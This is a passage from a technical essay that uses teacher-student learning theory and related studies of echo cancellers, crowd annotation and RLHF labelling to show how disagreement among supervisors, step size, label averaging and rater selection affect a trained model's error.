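
and the two sides balance at V = [η/(2 − η)](D + σ²), the last term in the formula for the length.

Step sizes of η = 0.5 and η = 1.5 remove old deviations at the same rate, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 × 0.5. But the larger step adds new deviations nine times as fast, so it leaves nine times as much noise in the weights. At η = 2 the student removes no old deviations and keeps adding new ones, so V grows for as long as training lasts.

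Disagreement therefore affects the student's error in two ways. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average teacher's error is D/2 lower than a typical teacher's. The departures from that average that remain in the student's weights add ½Dη/(2 − η) to the student's error. The two effects cancel at η = 1, where η/(2 − η) = 1.

At η = 1, each update replaces the student's component in direction x with the current teacher's. After long training, each part of the student is therefore copied from whichever teacher last labelled an example in that direction. If the teachers are equally good, the student ends up with the same length, 1, and the same overlap with the truth, R_B, as any one of them, so it is only as accurate as a single teacher. With smaller steps, the student blends what different teachers taught it in each direction.

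### The same factor in echo cancellers

Engineers have long known the factor η/(2 − η) from adaptive filters. On a speakerphone, the microphone picks up the loudspeaker, so the person at the other end hears an echo of their own voice. An echo canceller learns weights that predict the echo from the loudspeaker signal, then subtracts the prediction. The usual algorithm is normalised least mean squares (NLMS), which is the Widrow–Hoff rule with each update divided by the squared length of the input. Miyoshi and Okada's inputs already have length 1, so their student follows the same rule.

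Yu and Zhao (2015), in *A Novel Variable Step Size NLMS Algorithm*, give the ratio of the filter's excess squared error to the noise variance as approximately μ/(2 − μ), where μ is the step size. They used this ratio to predict the final error of a filter whose step size varies. In eight tests with 64 or 128 weights, four of them with inputs correlated over time, the predictions were within 12% of the simulated errors.

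The noise in a filter comes from whatever the microphone picks up besides the echo, including the person in the room. In the teacher–student model, the average teacher corresponds to the true echo path, and a single teacher's departure from that average corresponds to the noise. Noise is of no use to an engineer, but a developer benefits when teachers disagree, because their average is then better than the individuals. That is why η = 1 is a threshold in this model, whereas in filter theory it is only the step size at which learning is fastest.

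*An overview on optimized NLMS algorithms for acoustic echo cancellation* (Paleologu, Ciochină and colleagues, 2015) separates two effects of each update: it shrinks the existing error and adds new error from noise, much like the two terms in the equation for V. The existing error shrinks fastest at a step size of about 1, and the algorithm is stable for step sizes between 0 and 2. The error added by noise always grows with the step size and is zero only at a step size of 0, where the filter learns nothing.

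These round numbers assume a long list of weights. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) find in *Study of Switched Step-size Based Filtered-x NLMS Algorithm for Active Noise Cancellation* that, with L weights, learning is fastest at a step size of L/(L + 2) and stable up to 2L/(L + 2). With 2,000 weights these values are 0.999 and 1.998, practically the same as the round numbers, but with ten weights they are 0.83 and 1.67.

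The factor remains when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives the final error of ordinary gradient descent on noisy labels for such inputs. It has the same form, with η multiplied by the average variance of the input components. Since a teacher's departure from the average acts like label noise, the threshold should then lie where this product is 1. This result requires the labels to have finite variance. When Xiao and colleagues drew the noise from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values and has no finite variance, ordinary gradient descent failed to converge, but signSGD, which uses only the sign of each component of the update, still converged.

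The limit of 2 applies to linear students. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, studies students whose outputs are nonlinear functions of the weighted sum, and finds a similar balance between a pull that confines the weights and a "heating" that grows with the step size. For a student that squares the weighted sum and learns from noise-free labels, the heating exceeds the pull once the step size passes about 0.09. In the same units, the linear student's limit is 1, so the squaring student tolerates steps only about a tenth as large.

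### The threshold during training

All this describes a student that has finished learning, and real training often stops earlier. A panel might conceivably help early and hurt later, or the reverse. The equations rule this out. With the starting values above, their solution is

r = R_B (1 − e^(−ηt))

l² = L − 2(1 − D) e^(−ηt) + [1 − L + 2(1 − D)] e^(−η(2 − η)t)

where L is now the final value of l² given earlier. At t = 0 the exponentials are 1 and the formula gives l² = 1, as it should.

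To find the effect of similarity, ask how much l² would change if the average teacher's squared length, 1 − D, were slightly larger. At t = 0 the answer is zero, because the student has not learned anything yet. After that the effect grows at the rate

2η (e^(−ηt) − e^(−η(2 − η)t))

When η is below 1, η(2 − η) is larger than η, so the second exponential decays faster and the rate is always positive. When η is between 1 and 2, the rate is always negative. The effect starts at zero, so it then takes the sign of its rate. More similar teachers therefore make the student worse throughout training when η is below 1, and better throughout training when η is between 1 and 2.

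The same reasoning applies when the step size changes during training, as long as it never exceeds 1. The term 2η(1 − η)s is then never negative, so disagreement cannot hurt at any point in the run.

The gain from using several teachers builds slowly. At η = 0.3, after one example per weight (t = 1), a student of one teacher has an error of 0.678 and a student of three independent teachers has 0.670, a difference of only 0.008. The difference grows to 0.03 at t = 2, 0.08 at t = 5 and 0.12 at t = 10, and eventually reaches 0.14. At first it grows with the square of t, because the student must learn something from the teachers before their later labels can reinforce or contradict it. A developer who compared one supervisor with three in a short trial could easily conclude that the extra two were a waste of money.

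Harm from a large step shows up sooner. At η = 1.5, three teachers have already raised the error by 0.09 at t = 1.

In one of Miyoshi and Okada's simulations, with η = 0.3 and noise on the outputs, the student's error falls below its teachers' at about t = 5, which is roughly 10,000 examples with 2,000 weights. Without noise, the crossing comes earlier, at about t = 3.6, according to the equations for three independent teachers.

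A student can overtake its teacher without any averaging. At the same step size, the error of a student with a single noise-free teacher also dips slightly below its teacher's, to 0.29 at about t = 8, because the student's answers are still a little too small, which happens to reduce the error. Its error then returns to 0.30, while the error of the student with three teachers keeps falling, to 0.16.

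### Small steps and slow learning

A smaller step lowers the final error but slows learning. Because r approaches R_B at a rate of η, a student with a tenth of the step size needs ten times as many labels to get equally close. A smaller step also delays the benefit of disagreement. At η = 0.3, the student gets half of the eventual gain from three teachers by about t = 4.4. At η = 0.1, the eventual gain is larger, 0.16 instead of 0.14, but the student doesn't get half of it until t = 12.5.

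The best constant step therefore depends on how many labels the developer can afford. The equations give these errors for a student of three independent, noise-free teachers:

| Step size | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Falling | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

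With one label per weight, the best constant step size is 1, even though it gets no benefit from having three teachers. With five labels per weight, 0.5 is best, and the smallest step size shows its advantage only after about twenty labels per weight.

The last row uses a step that shrinks during training, following a rule that Paleologu and colleagues take from earlier work on echo cancellation. The best step at any moment is the fraction of the student's mean squared error that does not come from noise in the label. For the linear student, this fraction is V/(V + D + σ²). With these three teachers, it starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.27 at t = 5 and 0.06 at t = 20. In the long run, V shrinks roughly as D/t, just as the variance of a plain average shrinks with the number of labels.

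With one noise-free teacher, D and σ² are both zero, and the rule gives a step of 1 throughout. There is nothing to average, so the fastest step is also the best. The row for η = 1 gives this student's errors, because the number of teachers makes no difference at that step. The row below it shows that learning from three teachers need not be slower. With a suitable schedule, their student has a slightly lower error at t = 1 and a much lower one by t = 5.

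Nobody can observe V directly. Paleologu and colleagues note that the real part of the error is not available in practice and describe several ways to estimate it. Echo cancellers usually also contain a detector that slows or stops learning while people at both ends are talking, when most of the apparent error is somebody's voice. Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps a short list of step sizes, predicts how far each would leave the filter from its target, and uses the one with the smallest predicted distance, instead of setting the step by a formula for the optimum. Mignacco and Mori treat the whole schedule as a control problem and choose the step size at each moment.

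Yu and Zhao let the step size fall from 1.2 to 0.001 as the estimated real error shrinks. They chose the upper value by testing, and it is a little above what the theory recommends for random inputs. They keep the lower value above zero so that the filter can still track a changing system.

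## One good supervisor against many weaker ones

Developers rarely choose between one supervisor and several who are all equally good. More often the choice is between an expert and a group of ordinary raters. Miyoshi and Okada discuss only equal teachers, but they write their equations for teachers of any accuracy, and the general result follows from them. If the teachers take turns and their labels carry no noise, the student's final error is

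ε = ē − D (1 − η)/(2 − η)

Here ē, the mean of the teachers' individual errors, replaces 1 − R_B in the formula for equal teachers. D is still the teachers' disagreement, which equals 1 minus the squared length of the average teacher.

Since a student with a single noise-free teacher ends up with that teacher's error, e, the single teacher is the better choice when

e < ē − D (1 − η)/(2 − η)

At η = 1 the last term vanishes, so any teacher more accurate than the group's average beats the group. With smaller steps, the teacher has to beat that average by more than the reduction in error that comes from the group's disagreement.

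### How many ordinary teachers match an expert

Suppose the expert has an accuracy of 0.9, or an error of 0.1. Compare it with a group of K teachers with R_B = 0.7 and independent errors. Each teacher has an error of 0.3, and D is 0.51(1 − 1/K). The group does better than the expert only if its disagreement reduces its error by more than 0.2.

With very small steps the fraction is ½, so four teachers reduce the error by 0.191, to 0.109, and five reduce it by 0.204, to 0.096. At η = 0.3 the fraction is 0.41, so even an unlimited group reduces the error by only 0.21. At this step size, 21 teachers exactly match the expert, and it takes 22 to do better.

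| Step size | Ordinary teachers needed to beat the expert |
|---|---|
| Very small | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.35 | 222 |
| Above about 0.355 | No number is enough |

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If the ordinary teachers have a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.49, even an unlimited group with vanishing steps only matches the one good teacher, and at any higher similarity it does worse.

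The group does slightly better if the student only has to rank answers, because ranking depends only on the student's direction, not its length. By that standard, 17 teachers are enough to beat the one good supervisor at η = 0.3, and the highest step size at which a group can win rises to about 0.37.

The student also learns faster from the expert. With one consistent teacher, it can use η = 1, and its error is 0.106 after five labels per weight. With 22 ordinary teachers and η = 0.3, its error is still 0.197 after the same number of labels. But if an expert's label costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the group gives a lower error for the same money. One label per weight from the expert leaves an error of 0.43, while ten from the group leave 0.11.

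### Giving the better teacher more turns

A developer can also use both the good supervisor and the weaker ones. If the student draws teacher k with probability p_k, ē and the average teacher become weighted averages, Σ p_k e_k and Σ p_k B_k. The formula for the final error is otherwise unchanged.

The table shows the result for the expert and four ordinary teachers, all with independent errors:

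| Step size | Expert alone | Four others alone | Equal turns for all five | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.078 | 0.060 (expert takes 52% of turns) |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.081 (expert takes 64%) |

At η = 0.3, adding the four teachers with equal weights makes the student worse than training on the expert alone, but adding them with suitable weights makes it better. In general, giving a small share of the expert's turns to another teacher lowers the error if the gap between their individual errors is less than 2(1 − q)(1 − η)/(2 − η), where q is the similarity of the two. In this example the gap is 0.2 and q is 0.63, so sharing lowers the error up to a step size of about 0.63. At larger step sizes, the error is lowest when the expert supplies every label.

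### Estimating reliability from agreement

To choose the weights, the developer needs to know who is reliable. Agreement between teachers can provide this if their errors are independent, because the similarity of any two is then the product of their accuracies. With three teachers,

R_1² = q_12 q_13 / q_23

For the expert and two ordinary teachers, this gives 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.49 = 0.81, whose square root is the expert's accuracy of 0.9.

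Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that applies the same idea to categorical labels. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each label for each provisional answer. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of every answer, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The method needs several labels per question.

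Shared errors can skew the results of any such method. If the two ordinary teachers have a similarity of 0.8, the formula estimates the expert's accuracy at 0.70 and the ordinary teachers' at 0.89, nearly the reverse of the truth. Weights based on those estimates would work worse than giving the teachers equal turns. The approach also assumes that each question has one right answer, so it treats differences in what raters want as mistakes.

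### Learning reliability during training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while a language model is learning from the labels, which works even with one label per question. Their method gives each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1. It treats her label as a draw from the model's own prediction with probability β and as a random guess otherwise. For a question with n options,

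P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β)/n

Training adjusts the model and the β values together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. If an annotator keeps contradicting what the model has learned from everyone's labels, her β falls and her labels affect the model less.

In one test, the labels came from crowdworkers judging whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, ordinary training produced a model that was right 84.7% of the time, and REALM raised this to 92.4%. With all the labels for each comment, ordinary training reached 84.6%, majority voting 84.9%, Dawid–Skene 91.6% and REALM 93.5%. These crowds were unusually uneven in quality because the researchers had assembled them from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels. REALM made almost no difference on comments that trained raters of similar quality had labelled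 for emotion.

A simulated test comes closer to the problem of the expert and the group. One annotator gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the researchers add more and more annotators whom they call near-random. Every question still gets a single label, so the good annotator's share of the labels falls from a third to a tenth. The table gives the model's accuracy with REALM, followed by its accuracy with ordinary training:

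| Questions (number of options) | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (4) | 57.9% / 49.1% | 55.3% / 28.0% | 53.2% / 20.9% |
| ARC (4) | 42.6% / 40.5% | 42.8% / 37.9% | 40.8% / 32.8% |
| RiddleSense (5) | 46.0% / 36.2% | 38.7% / 25.0% | 34.9% / 20.5% |
| PubMedQA (3) | 49.4% / 40.6% | 48.4% / 27.2% | 42.6% / 19.5% |
| PIQA (2) | 65.2% / 46.3% | 54.3% / 42.4% | 43.6% / 39.5% |

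The added annotators are right only 10% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With ten annotators, 18% of all labels are correct, and each of the three wrong options gets about 27%. This explains how ordinary training could end up below chance on OpenBookQA. REALM lost less than five points there, and it learned a reliability of 0.74 for the good annotator and 0.004 for the others.

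It did much worse on PIQA, where questions have only two options. Annotators who are wrong 90% of the time nearly all choose the same wrong answer there, so they agree with one another far more than with the good annotator. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that their method has trouble telling annotators apart on two-option questions in general. That is a concern for preference data, which usually consists of choices between two answers.

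Dawid–Skene did worse still when a bad majority labelled every question. With one good annotator and two bad ones on OpenBookQA, it led to 19.4% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for majority voting and 56.6% for REALM.

Reliability can also vary by subject. In another simulation, each of three annotators was good at one of three sets of questions and poor at the other two. With the largest model, a version of REALM with a separate reliability for each annotator and subject reached 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 64.8% for training on the correct answers.

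### An expert compared with a crowd

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six crowdworkers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers, and agreed with the majority of workers on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous.

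The researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual workers, but only 0.47 between pairs of workers. We would expect this if the workers mostly don't share each other's errors and the expert makes fewer errors. If we use kappa as the measure of similarity, the workers' accuracy is the square root of 0.47, or about 0.69, and the expert's is 0.65/0.69, or about 0.95. These rough values are close to those in the example of the expert with R = 0.9.

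Taking the majority vote raised the crowd's kappa with the expert from 0.65 to 0.73. If the workers' errors were independent, kappa should have reached roughly 0.8, so the workers probably share some mistakes, though 120 comments are too few to be sure.

The same study compared the crowd with a single AI supervisor. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for about 24,800 comments did considerably better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, even though both were scored against the crowd's majority label. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28 and the human ones $316. The advantage depended on asking GPT-5.2 the question in the same two parts as the workers: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays them negatively.

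### How developers select raters

OpenAI and Anthropic selected human supervisors differently for two papers published in 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. One criterion was agreement with the company's researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

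In terms of the linear model, OpenAI tried to lower the mean individual error, while Anthropic accepted a higher one to get more disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the Anthropic team's hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good an investment as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Neither company's paper tests the two approaches against each other.

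The contractors OpenAI selected through screening agreed with one another less often than a separate group who had not taken the screening test (72.6% of the time against 77.3%). The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the selected contractors. The models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, so what they learned was mostly common to the whole group.

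Coyne argues that agreement is a suitable check on raters who apply the developer's standards or report facts, but not on raters meant to represent a population's varied preferences, because removing the dissenters would then remove some of the preferences the developer wanted to measure.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a mix of methods, including majority votes (Lv and colleagues) and filtering by AI judges (Tamber and colleagues). In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a limited number of comparisons under a strict protocol, then gave those comparisons as examples to AI judges, which labelled many more. Before they applied this process, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve their reward model.

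The Skywork team also tested how much its annotators' information and tools mattered. The starting reward model scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. When the same people also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt required, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants, it was 3.2. A rater's accuracy therefore depends partly on what the developer provides, and equipping an existing rater may work better than searching for an expert.

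### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of fixing each supervisor's share of the labels in advance, a developer can decide question by question. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together, so as to learn as much as possible from each label. Most of them extend the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter β for each annotator:

P(prefers a to b) = logistic[β (r_a − r_b)]

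Here r_a and r_b are the true rewards of the two answers. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer.

An annotator with a lower β is sometimes the better one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a perfectly reliable teacher reveals which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose one pair of answers differs in reward by 0.5 and another by 2. A teacher with β = 50 picks the better answer practically every time in both pairs. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second, so how often she makes mistakes shows that the first gap is smaller. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm selects the teacher whose next answer is expected to bring the learner's estimate closest to the truth, and it did better than always asking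 the most reliable teacher. The algorithm needs each teacher's β and relies on mistakes following the logistic formula. Noise gives linear teachers no such advantage, because their labels are numbers that already show the size of the gap.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) penalize the learner for each question and let it decide whether to ask at all. In their main test, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Over 20 versions of the task, a system that chose which professor to ask earned more reward than one given a professor at random. The system given random professors typically failed to find the best conference.

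However, two of the three professors gave almost no useful feedback. One answered at random, and another had a β of 0.01, so when two kinds of paper differed by three points of relevance, he picked the better one only 50.7% of the time. It would take thousands of his answers to measure that gap. The result is therefore better evidence for avoiding useless supervisors than for seeking out moderately noisy ones.

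## Averaging labels, batches or weights

In the basic model, the student is trained on one teacher's label per update and scored on its latest weights. These two choices produce the threshold at η = 1. A developer could instead average several labels before each update, average the updates, or average the resulting weights. Each option raises or removes the threshold without changing the teachers or the learning rule.

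### Several labels for each example

Suppose m teachers, picked at random from a large pool, label every example, and the student learns from the mean of their labels. A single label departs from the average teacher's answer with variance D, but the mean of m labels departs from it with variance only D/m. The noise in the student's weights falls by the same factor, and the final error becomes

ε = 1 − R_B − ½D [1 − η/(m(2 − η))]

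The bracket is zero when η/(2 − η) = m, so the threshold is at

η = 2m/(m + 1)

This is 4/3 for two labels, 3/2 for three and 1.82 for ten. The table gives the final error for a large pool of independent teachers with R_B = 0.7. A single teacher would leave an error of 0.30 in every row.

| Step size η | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
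| 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1.8 | 2.34 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

Small panels do better than this formula suggests, as long as each example's labels come from different teachers. In a panel of three, the teachers' departures from the panel average add up to zero, so the mean of any two departures is minus half the third. The variance of that mean is D/4 instead of D/2, and the threshold for two labels rises to 1.6.

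If all three teachers label every example, their departures from the average teacher cancel completely. The student in effect learns from that one consistent teacher, and it reaches the teacher's weights at any step size below 2. At η = 1.5, the error with three independent teachers is then 0.13, compared with 0.64 when they take turns.

Averaging K teachers' labels divides the variance of their random noise by K, though some noise remains. So a panel that labels every example together beats a typical member at every stable step size, whether or not its members are consistent.

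### Averaging over a batch

Training software usually calculates an update for each of the b examples in a batch and applies the mean. Two random inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 2,000 weights, the cosine between them is typically about 0.02, so correcting the student on one example hardly changes its answers on the others. If b is much smaller than the number of weights, the batch therefore has the same effect as b separate updates with a step of η/b. The threshold moves to η = b and the stability limit to η = 2b.

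With a batch of 32 and η = 1.5, the effective step is 0.047, and three independent teachers who take turns leave an error of 0.13. The student also learns 32 times more slowly per label than with a single-example step of 1.5. Developers who enlarge the batch often raise the learning rate in proportion, which restores both the speed and the noise. If the software adds up the updates instead of averaging them, the threshold stays at 1.

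Very large batches are different because their inputs overlap. For a batch of b random examples and N weights, a similar calculation gives a threshold of b/(1 + b/2N) and a stability limit of 2b/(1 + b/N). When b and N are both 2,000, these are about 1,333 and 2,000. As the batch grows further, the threshold approaches the limit, because the batch contains enough labels to average out the disagreement in every direction before the student takes a step. Mignacco and Mori mention enlarging the batch during training as an alternative to shrinking the step.

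*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how errors average out within a batch when language models learn to solve mathematics problems. Each label was the majority vote among the model's own attempts at a problem, and the researchers compared the resulting updates with those from the correct answers. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label did little damage even to its own problem. In the first batch of one run, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

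Random errors mostly shrink the update. If each correct reward flips with probability p, the expected update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so flipping 30% of rewards shortens it to 40% of its length without changing its direction. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a smaller step. Wilson and colleagues also flipped the same fraction of rewards by a rule that applied to every problem, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The update then no longer pointed in the correct direction. They prove that when errors point the same way across problems, some error remains in the update however large the batch is. Rewards from a trained reward model were also measurably worse than the correct ones.

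A larger batch from one human rater does not remove her consistent habits, because they recur across examples. Even in Wilson and colleagues' favourable case, the model trained on correct answers performed better in the end, although the two kinds of update pointed in almost the same direction at every stage the researchers examined.

### Averaging the student's weights over time

The developer can also leave the updates unchanged, keep a running mean of the student's fluctuating weights during training, and use that mean to answer questions. Given enough time, this mean converges to the average teacher at any stable step size.

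*Statistical Mechanics of Time Domain Ensemble Learning* calculates the gain for a student with one teacher, when both of them have random noise of variance σ² on their outputs. The method saves n copies of the student at widely separated times and averages their answers. Measured against the teacher's noisy answers, the final error is

ε = ½σ² [1 + (2 + η)/(n(2 − η))]

At η = 1, the error falls from 2σ² for one copy to ½σ² for very many, a quarter of the original. Averaging many students who learn side by side only halves the error. Miyoshi and Okada explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Linear and Nonlinear Time-Domain Ensemble Learning* that students who see the same examples become similar to one another, while copies from different times have learned from almost entirely different examples.

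The ratio of a quarter to a half understates the difference, because the remaining ½σ² is noise in the teacher's answers, which no student could predict. Measured against the teacher's noise-free answers, the average over time has no error, and the average of separate students has a third of a single student's error.

The study has only one teacher, but its result also applies to several, because in the linear model each teacher's deviation from the average acts like label noise. Averaging n well-separated copies of the weights divides their fluctuation by n, which makes the threshold 2n/(n + 1), the same as for n labels per example. For three independent teachers at η = 1.5, averaging the weights over a further ten labels per weight reduces the error from 0.64 to about 0.19, and longer averages approach 0.13. Averaging changes neither the labels nor the updates, so all the harm above η =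 1 comes from using the latest weights instead of their average.

The copies need to be far enough apart that they share little of the same deviation from the average teacher. A deviation fades as e^(−ηt), so at η = 1, two copies separated by t = 5 share less than 1% of it. At η = 0.1, they would need to be separated by t = 50 for the same result. The average should also leave out the start of training, when the student is still far from all its teachers.

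Miyoshi and Okada trained a student on yes-or-no answers from a teacher whose rule was too complicated for the student to represent. With small steps, the student's error fell to a minimum and then rose. At a step size of η = 0.2, averaging two copies of the student that were 10 apart gave a lower minimum than spacings of 5 or 20, so a developer would have to tune both the spacing and when to stop training.

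### Shrinking the step

A falling step size averages the labels within the student's own weights. If the student with a single weight uses a step of 1 for the first label, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, its weight is always the plain mean of the labels so far. With many weights, a step of 1/(1 + t) has nearly the same effect, and in the long run it does as well as the optimal schedule described earlier.

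A step above 1 at the beginning does no lasting harm, because later, smaller steps average away the noise it caused. But the steps must not shrink too quickly. With a step of 1/(1 + t)², even unlimited training would leave the student at 37% of its original distance from the average teacher.

Mignacco and Mori distinguish schedules that reduce the error most at each moment from those that give the lowest error at the end. The first kind can be much better than a constant step size but does not always give the lowest final error. In the linear model, the two are the same if the goal is to get close to the average teacher, because being closer to it now can never leave the student further away later.

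The best constant step for a run of a given length has a simple approximate formula. For small steps, the squared distance V from the average teacher is roughly V₀e^(−2ηt) + ½ηD, where V₀ is its value at the start. The first term is what the student has not yet learned and the second is the noise. Their sum is smallest at

η ≈ ln(4V₀t/D) / (2t)

For three independent teachers this is about 0.15 with 20 labels per weight and 0.04 with 100.

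Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, prove a closely related rule for a student trained on T teachers, drawn independently around a mean teacher. The student fits a set of examples from each teacher in turn and cannot return to earlier sets. Each fit includes a penalty, of strength λ, on moving away from the previous weights. When λ is large, the fraction of the way the student moves towards each new teacher is proportional to 1/λ, so a strong penalty works like a small step size.

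The best fixed strength grows as T/ln T. At that strength, the student moves towards each teacher by a fraction that shrinks as (ln T)/T, just as the best constant step does in the formula above. Karpel and colleagues also show that with a very long sequence and a very strong penalty, the student converges to the mean teacher.

Under any fixed strength, by contrast, the error eventually rises as the sequence gets longer, then levels off. The rise is less serious than it sounds because Karpel and colleagues measure error as the average distance from every teacher so far, and the student stays closest to the last few, who make up a shrinking share of the total.

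They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, using a linear model and a small neural network, after flipping 20% of the labels at random. The best strength grew roughly as T/ln T for both models, but the formula did not predict its exact value, mainly because pixels in an image are correlated. They advise finding the best strength for a short sequence and scaling it up in proportion, for instance 100-fold when going from 10 teachers to 1,000.

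### The same number of labels on more examples

Extra labels cost money, and a developer could spend it on new examples instead. Suppose one student gets m labels per example from a large pool and uses a step of η. Another gets one label per example, sees m times as many examples, and uses a step of η/m. Both use the same number of labels and approach the average teacher at the same average speed. The noise left in their weights is

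ηD/(2m − mη) with m labels per example

ηD/(2m − η) with one label per example

When η is small, the two noise levels are almost equal, so averaging m labels reduces noise about as much as making the step m times smaller. At larger steps, the student with fresh examples has less noise. With m = 3 and η = 1, its noise is D/5 instead of D/3. The same comparison holds throughout training, so in this model one label on each of many examples is never worse than several labels on fewer.

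The exception is a small fixed panel whose members all label every example, because their disagreement then cancels completely. With three consistent, independent teachers and the best step sizes for each method, separate labels on fresh examples work better at first, but the full panel works better after about 11 labels per weight.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of preparing new examples. If preparing an example costs as much as labelling it once, collecting three labels per example instead of one halves the number of examples a developer can afford but cuts the noise per example to a third. Repeated labels are then the better use of the budget late in training, when noise is the main problem.

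*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how to divide compute between more prompts and more answers per prompt when a language model trains on its own answers. If only generating answers takes compute, the theory strongly favours more prompts. If processing each new prompt also takes compute, the best number of answers per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of that compute relative to the compute needed to generate text. For example, if processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute, it is worth generating four times as many answers to each.

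### Votes and choices between two options

Real raters usually choose between two answers, and then it matters whether the developer keeps all their choices or only the majority verdict. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare the two for n items with m labels each. In their main model, all raters follow the same underlying rule, but they make more mistakes on close calls, according to a logistic curve. The variance in the direction of the learned weights is proportional to

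1/(nm) when training uses every label

1/(n√m) when training uses majority votes

Cheng and colleagues keep the number of items fixed, but their formulas also apply to a fixed labeling budget. Suppose a developer can afford 90,000 labels. Labeling 90,000 items once each gives about the same accuracy as labeling 10,000 items nine times each, if training uses every label. If training uses only the majority votes, labeling 10,000 items nine times each gives about the same accuracy as labeling roughly 30,000 items once each.

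The vote loses information because it almost always comes out the same way on a clear-cut item, regardless of how clear-cut the item is. Only close items still help locate the boundary between the two answers, and their share of the data shrinks to about 1/√m as the panel size m grows. The loss is smaller when most items are close. Training on votes also makes the model overconfident, because it learns the probability that a panel would choose an answer, which is more extreme than the probability that one rater would.

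Majority votes are safer when the assumed curve is wrong or raters follow different curves. In those cases, adding more labels per item eventually stops improving the method that uses them all, while majority votes continue to improve at their slower rate. This favors voting once the labels exist, but it is a weak reason to buy repeated labels, because at a fixed budget the variance with votes still grows roughly as √m.

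On two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models trained on all the labels made fewer classification errors than models trained on votes. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld found that classifiers often do better with a single noisy label per example than with repeated ones. Repeated labels were extremely important in some cases, depending on the classifier's flexibility, the workers' accuracy and the size of the budget.

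### Experiments with images, text and preferences

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that separate labels are better when raters are few or make many mistakes, and that combined labels are better otherwise. Its theory compares upper limits on the error, which may not rank the methods correctly in practice, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

In CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs, each image has three labels, and about 18% of the labels are wrong. An image classifier reached 89.8% accuracy when trained on separate labels and 89.5% when trained on majority votes. This difference could easily be chance, since a test by Wei and colleagues across three training methods gives a p-value of 0.71, though they count it as a win for separate labels. In CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image and fewer mistakes, majority votes did better. With 49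 labels per image, accuracy was 81.7% for majority votes and 80.8% for separate labels, a statistically significant difference.

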